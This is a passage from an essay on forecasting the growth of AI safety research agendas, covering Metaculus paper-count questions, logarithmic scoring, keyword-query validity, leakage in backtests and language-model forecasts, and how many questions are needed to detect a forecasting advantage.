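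A question about reinforcement learning papers had the opposite pattern. The median of about 4,030 was 19% above the result of about 3,380, a miss similar to the one on the two-year safety question, but Metaculus reports a Baseline score of −3.2 and a Peer score of 27.6. The Baseline score was poor because the crowd was much more confident here, with quartiles only about 6% from the median, and because the question's range ran only from 2,000 to 6,000, which made the flat distribution a good forecast already. The range for the two-year safety question ran from 400 to 6,500, so a flat distribution put most of its probability on numbers nobody expected.

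The Baseline score therefore depends partly on the range that the question's author chose. The Peer score is more useful for comparing people who answered the same questions, but it doesn't measure how much the group as a whole knew. To assess that, a forecaster can compare the crowd's forecast with a sensible reference, such as a distribution based on the growth of comparable agendas.

A range can also be too narrow for the growth that people expect. Metaculus capped the range at 20,000 for a question on the number of few-shot learning papers from 2020 through 2026, and forecasters put 47% of their probability above the cap. Above the cap, the question becomes yes-or-no, so forecasters can't say whether they expect 21,000 papers or 60,000.

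### Why growth belongs on a logarithmic scale

Errors measured in number of papers are hard to compare between small and large agendas. Missing by 50 papers is a serious error if the result is 100 but a trivial one if it is 5,000. Taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the result before scoring makes the error depend on their ratio. Forecasting 200 when the result is 100 then counts as much as forecasting 2,000 when it is 1,000, or 50 when it is 100, because each forecast is wrong by a factor of two.

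The three resolved safety questions show how much this matters. The table gives the average quantile score for the two quartiles and the median.

| Question | Score in papers | Score on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Six months, result 260 | 12.8 | 0.046 |
| One year, result 560 | 19.8 | 0.034 |
| Two years, result 1,211 | 90.4 | 0.065 |

When error is measured in number of papers, the two-year forecast looks seven times as bad as the six-month forecast, mostly because it concerns a larger number. On the logarithmic scale, it is 1.4 times as bad. The one-year forecast looks worse than the six-month forecast when measured in papers, but it has the smallest proportional error of the three. If a forecaster averaged the raw scores over many agendas, the largest agendas would dominate the average.

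People's expectations about growth also tend to be lopsided in raw numbers. For papers from February 2021 to February 2031, the Metaculus forecast has a median of 14,370 and quartiles of 8,374 and 23,400. The upper quartile is 9,030 papers above the median, while the lower is only 5,996 below it. The ratios are nearly equal, since the upper quartile is 1.63 times the median and the median is 1.72 times the lower quartile. A distribution that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale would describe this forecast well, and it assigns no probability to a negative number of papers.

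The choice of scale affects the CRPS and the quantile score but not comparisons by logarithmic score. Switching scales multiplies every forecaster's density at the result by the same factor, so the differences between their logarithmic scores stay the same.

A logarithmic scale works poorly for very small agendas because it can't handle a result of zero and treats a rise from two papers to four the same as any other doubling. The remedy is to score agendas with fewer than about 20 papers separately, or to forecast them in raw numbers.

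### The question due on December 31

The longest forecast close to resolution covers papers from 2021 through 2026. *AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, a 2022 essay by BellardiaLemonus, gave the crowd's median as 6,600, with quartiles of 3,800 and 11,000. Forecasters could update until February 2025, and the final median was 7,121, with quartiles of 4,841 and about 10,060, according to Metaculus. With three more years of information, forecasters narrowed the range but hardly moved the median.

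The current count is unclear. Metaculus shows the crowd's estimate for this question, not a running total, and the last resolved question in the series ended in February 2023. BellardiaLemonus counted 558 papers for 2021. From there, steady growth of 30% a year gives almost exactly the median. Growth of 16% a year, as in the second year of the series, gives about 5,000 papers, close to the lower quartile. The arXiv keyword counts in *A genealogy of AI safety*, which use a different query, roughly doubled every year from 2022 to 2025. If this series did the same, it passed the upper quartile before the end of 2025. The total therefore seems more likely to be above the median than below it.

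The median also fits poorly with the median for the ten years to February 2031. The difference between them leaves about 1,800 papers a year after 2026, but if yearly output grows steadily and the total reaches 7,121, 2026 alone has more than 2,000. The two medians therefore imply that output will fall after 2026, which few of the forecasters can have meant. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. Anyone who forecasts totals for several dates can check for this problem by working out the yearly figures they imply.

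### What a fixed keyword list measures after six years

The questions in this series count arXiv search results. The count is easy to repeat, since BellardiaLemonus's 558 for the calendar year 2021 nearly matches the official 560 for a year that began two weeks later. But it measures how many papers use certain words, and the series title is misleading about which words matter. BellardiaLemonus found 1,557 matching papers from 2000 to 2021, but only 67 arXiv papers up to 2022 with the exact phrase "AI safety". At least nineteen out of twenty papers must therefore have matched "interpretability" or "explainability" instead. The count can include a paper on explaining a tumor classifier to doctors, and may miss one on debate between AI systems.

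Interpretability researchers have developed new vocabulary since 2020. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of the 2025 Shallow Review, lists 44 papers under sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, and 12 under data attribution, which traces a model's behavior to examples in its training data. Their abstracts can describe this work without the word "interpretability", while researchers in other fields can call a method interpretable without studying interpretability. New names lower the keyword count relative to the amount of research and looser use raises it, and the total doesn't show which effect is larger.

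Small details of the query also affect the count, such as whether it matches "explainable" as well as "explainability". The question writer should put the exact query in the resolution text and save the search results at the start. At resolution, two coders could read 200 matching papers from the first year and 200 from the last. If 60% of the first sample and 40% of the last concern the intended research, a threefold rise in matches means only a twofold rise in that research. A search with newer terms would give some idea of which papers the original query misses.

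### Good rankings with bad amounts

A forecaster can know which topics' share of papers will grow without knowing by how much. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested simple forecasting methods on about 98,000 AI papers from arXiv, labeled with 202 topics. The methods used papers from October 2023 to September 2024 to predict how much each topic's share of papers would change in the following 12 months.

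Linear extrapolation extends each topic's monthly trend. Citation momentum adds up the citations that a topic's papers have received. Author momentum adds up a measure of their authors' standing, such as the h-index (an author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). Ajith and colleagues used earlier data to set a single scale for all topics, which both momentum methods use to convert these sums into numbers of papers.

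Ajith and colleagues report two scores. The correlation is high if topics with large predicted gains tend to have large actual gains, whatever the size of the predictions. R² also depends on the amounts:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average change)

It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than giving every topic the average change that actually occurred.

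| Method | Correlation | R² | Best R² after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation momentum | 0.61 | −2.37 | 0.37 |
| Linear extrapolation | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Author momentum (h-index) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Author momentum (number of papers) | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.18 |

Citation momentum had the highest correlation, but its squared errors were 3.37 times those from forecasting the average change for every topic. For example, suppose three topics change by +1, 0 and −1 percentage points and the forecasts are +4, 0 and −4. The correlation is 1, but R² is 1 − 18/2 = −8.

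The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the highest R² possible after rescaling or shifting a method's forecasts. On that measure, citation momentum has the most useful information of the four methods. But the best scale is known only in hindsight, and the scale from earlier data failed badly. Citation momentum's advantage also disappeared when Ajith and colleagues forecast 4,334 pairs of topics, where it had a correlation of 0.43 and linear extrapolation had 0.57.

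The right score depends on what the forecast is for. A funder who wants ten topics to look into needs a good ranking and can use citation momentum, at least for single topics. That ranking can be scored by correlation or, better, by how many of the ten topics end up among the fastest growing. An institute deciding how many people to hire needs to know the amount of growth and would do better with linear extrapolation, although its R² of 0.15 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Reporting both correlation and R² shows that citation momentum ranks topics usefully but makes large errors in the amounts.

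None of these forecasts includes a range, so they can't show a method's uncertainty. The changes are also measured in percentage points, so a topic that goes from 10% to 11% of papers counts as much as one that triples from 0.5% to 1.5%. A quantile score on a logarithmic scale deals with both problems for growth forecasts.

For scalable oversight, the forecaster can add to the yes-or-no question a numerical one about the factor by which the agenda's share of safety papers will change between 2026 and 2028. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, the following answer is consistent with a 20% chance that the share rises by at least a quarter.

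| Chance that the result is lower | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth factor | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.55 |

The quantile score suits this question better than the logarithmic score because the judges have to decide borderline papers. In the trial run, a disagreement over 14 papers was enough to change the answer to the yes-or-no question from no to yes. On the numerical question, the same disagreement moves the growth factor from about 1.0 to about 1.3, and the quantile score gets worse gradually as the result moves away from the forecast's median.

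## Testing indicators on past agendas

The forecasts for scalable oversight so far rest on a base rate of about 20%. To go well above or below that rate, a forecaster needs an indicator, such as recent growth or an influx of new authors, and some evidence that it predicts growth. Waiting until 2029 for that evidence is slow, so most people who study growth in research backtest indicators on past dates instead.

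A backtest of an indicator has five steps:

1. Choose the past forecast dates before looking at any results.
2. Rebuild the list of agendas as it stood on each date, including those that later shrank, merged or died.
3. Compute the indicator from data that existed on that date, and turn it into probabilities by a rule fixed in advance.
4. Apply one outcome rule to every agenda.
5. Compare the scores with those of two simple forecasts, the base rate and an extrapolation of each agenda's recent trend.

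The second step takes the most work, because nobody maintains a list of dead agendas. For a forecast date in late 2023, a forecaster could use the Shallow Review published that year and the appendix that lists its "graveyard". For 2022, they would have to search older surveys, funders' calls for proposals and workshop programs. The last step screens out indicators that add nothing to what everyone can already see. For example, a count of new authors isn't worth collecting if it predicts growth no better than last year's growth does.

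### How the future gets into a backtest

Information from after the forecast date can enter at any of these steps. Such leakage usually makes an indicator look better than it is.

Later information most commonly leaks into a test through a list drawn up with hindsight. In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from 25 AI topics that were well established by 2024 and worked backward to 66 early research directions that preceded them. They kept a direction only if its frequency rose again in 2024. That is a reasonable way to test whether an AI system can find the origins of a known topic (the best system had an F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, of 10.1%). But because every direction on the list grew, the list can't show how often similar-looking directions failed to grow.

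Questions written afterward have a similar bias. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that news reports rarely cover things that unsurprisingly didn't happen, so questions based on old news overrepresent surprising events. Similarly, someone in 2026 might ask whether chain-of-thought monitoring would have looked promising in 2022. Few people in 2022 would have listed it, and the test omits the many ideas they would have listed instead.

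Citation clusters can also contain later information, because an algorithm may group a 2015 paper according to who cited it in 2024. Old clusters don't stay available. In August 2021, a major update of the citation map replaced all eight of CSET's clusters of safety research before the results came out the following February, though each had a fairly similar successor. Repeating the work from the original clusters requires a saved copy of the old map.

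Even a database of published papers changes after its release. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* measured these changes in the biomedical index PubMed. Update files issued after PubMed's annual release replaced about 1.3 million of its 40 million records. When the author reran an unchanged program on the updated data, it picked the same twenty topics for June 2025 but put eight of them in a different order. The difference is small, but a forecaster can avoid it by saving the data.

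Index terms cause larger errors. PubMed's indexers attach standard subject terms to papers, and they sometimes add new terms to old papers. One term created in 2019 appears on articles from 2006, so a backtest set in 2010 could detect a topic that had no name yet. Another term had 1,411 papers on the day it was created, which looks like sudden growth in a topic that had existed for years.

Keyword searches of AI papers can also include terms that didn't exist at the time of the forecast. *A genealogy of AI safety* includes DPO, a training method first published in 2023, in its search for RLHF papers. Later terms are fine for measuring the outcome, but they don't belong in an indicator for 2022 because a forecaster couldn't have searched for them then.

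Headcounts can also leak later information into a backtest. The public count of safety researchers uses 2025 staff numbers for every earlier year, so an organization that has hired heavily since 2022 already looks large in 2022. Size in 2022 would then seem to predict growth, because the 2022 figure already includes people hired later.

Finally, the person running a backtest can mistakenly use information from after the forecast date. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* describes a revision of its detector, tested during development, that judged topics from 2021 using data up to 2025, including the later decline in papers on COVID-19. The revision did far worse without the later data. Trying many indicators and reporting the best one is a milder form of the same mistake. On an earlier version of the test, the best combination of methods chosen after seeing the scores found 88 topics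 that grew, while the same procedure run blind found 82. The paper also reports that several promising indicators, such as how widely a topic had spread across journals, mostly measured the topic's size.

### Language models that remember the outcome

A forecaster could also prompt a language model to predict, as if it were December 2022, which agendas will grow. But a model trained in 2025 has learned from text about ChatGPT and the boom in RLHF, and this may affect its predictions despite the prompt.

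Telling the model to ignore what it knows removes only part of the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Without that instruction, the models did much better on events from before the end of their training than on later ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. The forecasts were still too good even though, in about 98% to 99% of cases, the models' written reasoning contained no reference to later facts.

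It is unlikely that the later questions were simply harder. On the same questions from late 2024, a DeepSeek model whose training data probably included the answers had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, had 0.204. The two had similar scores on questions too recent to be in either model's training data. Asking a model to think step by step doesn't solve the problem either, and *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that it can make the model worse at keeping to a cutoff date.

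A vague memory is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the leaked forecast as a mixture of an honest forecast and the outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the weight of the model's memory of the outcome in its forecast, from 0 for no memory to 1 for a complete one. The memory multiplies the forecast's error by (1 − w) and its Brier score by (1 − w)². Suppose a model would give an agenda a 20% chance of growing without the memory, and the agenda grew. The Brier score would be 0.64. With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 60% and the score falls to 0.16, which is three-quarters of the way to the score of 0 that a complete memory would produce.

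The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' training ended, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which an auditor would read as leakage. The gap probably has a legitimate cause, which is that a model's training data is more informative about the months just after training than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie prove that an auditor can't distinguish this effect from memorization using scores alone. The auditor needs outside information, such as a sudden jump in error exactly at the training cutoff, or a second model that can't have seen the outcomes but loses accuracy over time at the same rate.

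But stated cutoff dates are approximate. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

Web search can also leak later information into these tests. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports that about a third of the pages returned by date-restricted searches on Google and DuckDuckGo contained information from after the chosen date. Even when a page predates the cutoff, its ranking can reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

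Researchers have tried several remedies for leakage. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) presents a method that breaks a model's reasons into single claims and checks when each became known. *ForeSci* (2026), a test of AI agents that forecast directions in AI research, includes an audit for answers that assume something already existed when it first appeared after the cutoff. Both can catch leaks that appear in the text, but the clean reasoning that Li, Wang and colleagues found suggests that many leaks don't appear there.

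A more thorough remedy is to train separate models on text from before each year, as in *DatedGPT* (2026). In its test on stock prices, giving the model later knowledge raised the portfolio's return from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent), which shows how much a backtest can overstate the performance of a model trained on later text. But a model trained only on text up to 2022 is a poor substitute for the one a forecaster would use today.

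For agendas, it is simplest to backtest indicators that are plain arithmetic, such as last year's growth, and to test language models only on forecasts about the future. Knowledge of later outcomes doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it can affect the choice of indicator, since anyone picking indicators in 2026 knows that RLHF grew quickly.

### The Observatory's growth models

ETO's map of science flags citation clusters predicted to grow exceptionally over three years, with exceptional growth defined by the same 8% rule as the study by Klavans and colleagues. According to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, the first model behind the flags used four parameters, which made it easy to explain. Over time, only about 10% of the clusters it flagged grew as predicted. Fewer than 9% of clusters in ETO's newer data grow that fast, so the flags were probably little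 better than random picks. This comparison is rough because the two percentages may come from different sets of clusters.

In 2026, ETO replaced this model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, including its publication history, its age, the types of documents in it and the number of international collaborations. ETO trained the network on forecasts dated 2015 to 2022, with data going back to 2000, and reports "huge gains in predictive power". ETO can't explain the network's flags the way it could explain the old model's.

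The gains come from a test in which ETO trained the network on 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%, with the same forecast years in both groups. This measures how well the network handles clusters that were not in its training data, but not how well it handles new years. Suppose a training cluster on language models in 2020 had grown enormously by 2023. The network could learn that clusters with similar features took off in those years and apply this to a related test cluster from 2020, using information that a real forecaster in 2020 would not have had.

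A split by date would be closer to real forecasting. ETO could train on forecasts from 2015 to 2019, whose outcomes were known by the end of 2022, and test on forecasts from 2022, whose outcomes were known by the end of 2025. It would have to leave out the forecasts from 2020 and 2021, because their outcomes came after the test date. ETO has published its code, so someone else could run this test. Some later information would still leak in, since the clusters come from a recent version of the map.

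Forecasters also need to convert the network's flags before using them as probabilities. Because growth is rare, ETO repeated the growing clusters in the training data so that the network couldn't score well by always predicting no growth. This repetition makes growth look much more common in the training data than it is. Forecasters should therefore use the rate at which flagged clusters grew in a test without repeated clusters.

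### Sealed lists and a secret detector

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* sets out a stricter protocol. On a chosen date, before anyone can know the outcome, the forecaster fixes the data date, the candidate topics, the outcome rule and the comparison with chance. The forecaster then submits a list of fixed length, here twenty topics a year. The length is fixed so that forecasters can't keep adding topics until one succeeds.

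A topic succeeds if its yearly number of records at least triples, to 100 or more, between the year before the list's date and the third year after it. It fails if the number falls by at least 30% over the same period. Of all tracked topics, 1.4% succeed and 9.4% fail.

The protocol was applied to a detector of emerging topics, using PubMed data and lists dated June 30 of each year from 2017 to 2022. The six lists have 120 places in total.

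| How the 120 places were filled | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all tracked topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Largest topics | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection, a published method for spotting sudden surges | 45 | 10 |
| At random from the detector's own candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| The detector | 85 | 3 |

How far the detector beats chance depends on which topics the random draw includes. The detector first narrows all tracked topics to a pool of candidates, then picks twenty a year from that pool. Its 85 successes are 47 times as many as a random draw from all topics would produce, but only 3.2 times as many as a random draw from the pool would. Most of its advantage over all topics therefore comes from choosing the pool. Reporting only the first comparison would make the final ranking look far better than it is.

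The table also contains the best evidence here on recent growth as an indicator. Picking the fastest-growing topics gave 12 times as many successes as chance, but also more than four times as many failures. Many of the failed topics had presumably just peaked. A funder could accept that if a failed topic costs little, but a doctoral student choosing a single topic would be more likely to pick a failure than a success.

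The detector's results deserve much less trust than the protocol. Loxyn, a French company in which the author has a financial interest, owns the detector and sells its lists. The detector's design is unpublished, including the rule for choosing the pool. The author developed it over several months, already knowing the outcomes for 2017 to 2022. The author acknowledges all of this and says the past results can't support any claim about future performance.

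To check whether the results depended on the outcome rule, the author changed one part of it at a time.

| Change to the outcome rule | Successes, detector | Successes, chance | Ratio | Failures, detector and chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 26.7 | 3.2 | 3 and 15.1 |
| Doubling instead of tripling | 99 | 32.5 | 3.0 | 3 and 15.1 |
| Quadrupling | 65 | 17.9 | 3.6 | 3 and 15.1 |
| At least 50 records | 86 | 30.9 | 2.8 | 3 and 15.1 |
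| At least 200 records | 57 | 11.3 | 5.0 | 3 and 15.1 |
| Two years instead of three | 65 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 2 and 13.1 |
| Four years (100 places) | 67 | 26.9 | 2.5 | 2 and 12.5 |
| Growth measured from a year earlier | 102 | 33.3 | 3.1 | 0 and 6.1 |
| Failure means a fall of half | 85 | 26.7 | 3.2 | 2 and 9.5 |
| Failure means a fall of a fifth | 85 | 26.7 | 3.2 | 3 and 19.8 |

The detector has at least 2.5 times as many successes as chance (a random draw from its own pool) under all nine variants, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain its lead. But all nine variants use the same 120 places from the same years, so the detector would do well under all of them if the author's knowledge of those years shaped it.

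This rule would need changes for AI safety. By the earlier estimates for the tracker, only interpretability and alignment training had 100 conference papers in 2025, so no other agenda could have counted as a success, however fast it grew.

### The comparison with eight funders

The same paper compares the detector with eight research funders, including the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the European Commission, Wellcome and the Gates Foundation. For each funder and year, the author took the topics in the detector's pool that were named in the most grants, up to a limit of twenty. Between 20.8% and 35.8% of these topics succeeded, depending on the funder. The success rate was 22.3% for randomly drawn topics and 70.8% for the detector's.

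This doesn't show that the detector chooses better than the funders, who try to improve health or knowledge, not predict which literature will triple. The method found a grant only if its text contained the topic's exact name, and nobody has checked the matches by hand. Ranking topics by number of grants probably also favors large, established topics, and the earlier table shows that the largest topics never triple.

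The timing results are more favorable to the funders. The detector's successful picks covered 63 differently named topics, and NIH had named 56 of them in a grant before the detector listed them, typically almost five years earlier. The list at first seemed to be ahead of several funders on ten or more topics, but most of those cases disappeared after a search for older names. Wellcome, for instance, had funded work on the bacterium *Clostridium difficile* before it was renamed *Clostridioides difficile*. A comparison of safety funders would have the same problem with "scalable oversight" and "amplified oversight".

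The real test of the detector will be six lists that the author sealed in September and October 2026. Five will be judged in early 2029 and one in early 2030. Only the last two lists use exactly the program that produced the 85 successes. If that result holds up, about 14 of the twenty topics in each of these two lists should succeed, compared with between four and five by chance in the past data. The author has promised to publish the result even if the lists do no better than chance.

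### A small backtest on the safety subdomains

The conference tracker's 17 subdomains allow a similar test for AI safety, on a much smaller scale. The forecast date is the end of 2022 and the outcome year is 2025. An agenda counts as having grown if its share of safety papers rose by at least a quarter, the same threshold as in the scalable oversight forecast. The indicator is recent growth, so an agenda gets a flag if its share rose from 2021 to 2022.

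The compilers drew up the 17 subdomains in 2026, and some of them hardly existed in 2022, so the list itself leaks later knowledge into the test. Requiring at least three papers in 2022 removes most of those subdomains. The 2025 figures below are the earlier estimates. The 2021 and 2022 figures are invented, but together with those for the other subdomains they add up to the tracker's real totals of 31 and 48. The tracker's public files contain the exact numbers.

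| Agenda (2021 and 2022 invented) | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 | Flag | Change in share, 2022 to 2025 | Grew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 12 | 15 | 95 | No | × 0.41 | No |
| Interpretability | 6 | 12 | 210 | Yes | × 1.13 | No |
| Alignment training | 3 | 6 | 146 | Yes | × 1.57 | Yes |
| Scalable oversight | 2 | 4 | 52 | Yes | × 0.84 | No |
| Red-teaming | 1 | 3 | 91 | Yes | × 1.96 | Yes |
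| Safeguards | 2 | 3 | 64 | No | × 1.38 | Yes |
| Agent foundations | 4 | 3 | 9 | No | × 0.19 | No |

Only seven of the 17 subdomains are left. Two of the four flagged agendas grew, compared with one of the three others. If the forecaster had decided in advance to give flagged agendas a 40% chance of growth and the others 10%, the average Brier score would be 0.267. Giving every agenda the base rate of 20% would score 0.297, which is 0.030 worse. Recent growth is already a simple extrapolation, so this test doesn't need a separate comparison with one, but any more elaborate indicator would have to score better than recent growth.

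Suppose that by 2025 scalable oversight had merged with alignment training, for example because most research on debate had come to use it for training models. If the judge recounts each agenda under its frozen definition, the table doesn't change. If the judge instead credits each agenda with all 198 papers of the merged one, scalable oversight's share more than triples and the agenda counts as having grown.

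| Rule for the merger | Indicator's Brier score | Base rate's Brier score | Indicator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recount under the frozen definition | 0.267 | 0.297 | 0.030 |
| Inherit all papers | 0.296 | 0.383 | 0.087 |

The verdict on scalable oversight reverses. The verdict on the indicator stays the same, though the indicator's lead nearly triples. If agent foundations had merged with interpretability instead, inheritance would have counted an unflagged agenda as having grown, and the lead would have shrunk to 0.001.

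Real counts for two agendas also show that the result depends on the rule. In the arXiv data from *A genealogy of AI safety*, the total number of safety papers rose by 22% from 2021 to 2022. Interpretability papers rose by 17%, so the indicator does not flag that agenda, while RLHF papers rose by 72%, so it flags RLHF. By 2025, interpretability had lost about 9% of its share of safety papers, and RLHF papers had multiplied 41-fold, far more than the field, so the indicator was right about both. But under a frozen definition that excludes ordinary engineering, RLHF would count as having grown only if at least 480 of its 1,777 papers from 2025 (27%) qualified, and nobody has published a count of how many do.

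### How little a few agendas can prove

The indicator's lead of 0.030 is an average of seven differences, which range from 0.28 in its favor to 0.17 against it. The 95% interval for the true lead runs from about −0.14 to 0.20, so the indicator could be much better than the base rate or much worse. A single paper can also change the lead. If safeguards had had one paper in 2021 instead of two, it would have received a flag, and the lead would have been 0.094.

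A realistic advantage is small, so it takes many questions to detect one. Suppose that two forecasters' Brier scores differ by 0.02 on average, and that the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. With n independent questions, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.15/√n on either side of the average. It excludes zero only if that is less than 0.02:

n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 216

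With all 17 subdomains, the interval would extend 0.07 on either side, more than three times the 0.02 advantage it is meant to detect. With 216 questions, the interval would have only about a 50% chance of excluding zero, because the sample average will fall below 0.02 about half the time. The forecasters need about 440 questions to raise that chance to 80%.

These figures assume that the questions are independent, and forecasts about agendas aren't. When ChatGPT came out, it gave a push to red-teaming, safeguards and alignment training all at once. A forecaster who had bet on language models would have been right about all three, but for one reason, and deserves credit for something closer to one correct forecast than three. If every pair of questions has a correlation of r in its score differences, then n questions are worth only

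n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 216 questions are worth fewer than 10, and no number of questions can ever be worth more than 10. With a correlation of 0.02, they are worth about 41. Measuring shares instead of paper counts removes the effect of a boom that lifts every agenda equally, but not of one that lifts half the agendas at the expense of the rest.

### Getting more evidence

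Repeating the test at several dates adds fewer independent questions than the number of dates suggests. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict research ideas for 52 machine-learning topics at 12 monthly dates, for a total of 624 cases. Each forecast covered roughly the next four months, so neighboring forecasts shared most of their outcomes. If the results for one topic had a correlation of 0.5 between any two dates, the 12 dates would provide about as much information as 1.8 independent dates, and the 624 cases about as much as 96 independent cases. With a three-year horizon, two forecasts for the same agenda must be made at least three years apart to avoid sharing outcome years, and safety research has little usable data from before 2019.

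The analysis should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole agendas, keeping all the dates of each agenda together. The forecaster draws agendas at random, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original list, then calculates the average difference in scores. After repeating this thousands of times, the forecaster takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Li, Tang and colleagues did this with 10,000 samples of their topics. They warn that the method doesn't account for overlap between topics, since one paper can belong to several. The method is also unreliable with only seven agendas, because every sample is drawn from the same few cases.

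AI research in general provides far more test cases than safety agendas do, but even the 223 topics in Khanbayov and Kurban's test are barely enough. Their warning signature beat the base rate by 0.008, with an interval from about −0.001 to 0.018 if the topics are independent. An indicator that works for federated learning may also fail for scalable oversight, whose growth depends more on a few funders and companies. A sensible compromise is to choose the indicator and its probabilities using general AI topics, then apply them unchanged to safety agendas as a final check.

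Forecasts registered now avoid most of the leaks because the outcomes don't exist yet. A forecaster can publish the probabilities with a date. To keep them private at first, the forecaster can instead publish a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and reveal the file later. This proves that the forecast existed by the date the fingerprint was published. But someone could publish fingerprints of ten different forecasts and reveal only the best, so the forecaster also has to announce in advance how many there are and which one counts.

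Registered forecasts accumulate slowly. Someone who forecasts the tracker's 12 larger subdomains every December will need 18 years to reach 216 questions, and will need more questions if the outcomes are correlated. Adding the roughly 70 agendas in the Shallow Review would shorten this to about three years of forecasts, plus the wait for the last outcomes. But many of those agendas overlap, and each would first need a fixed definition.
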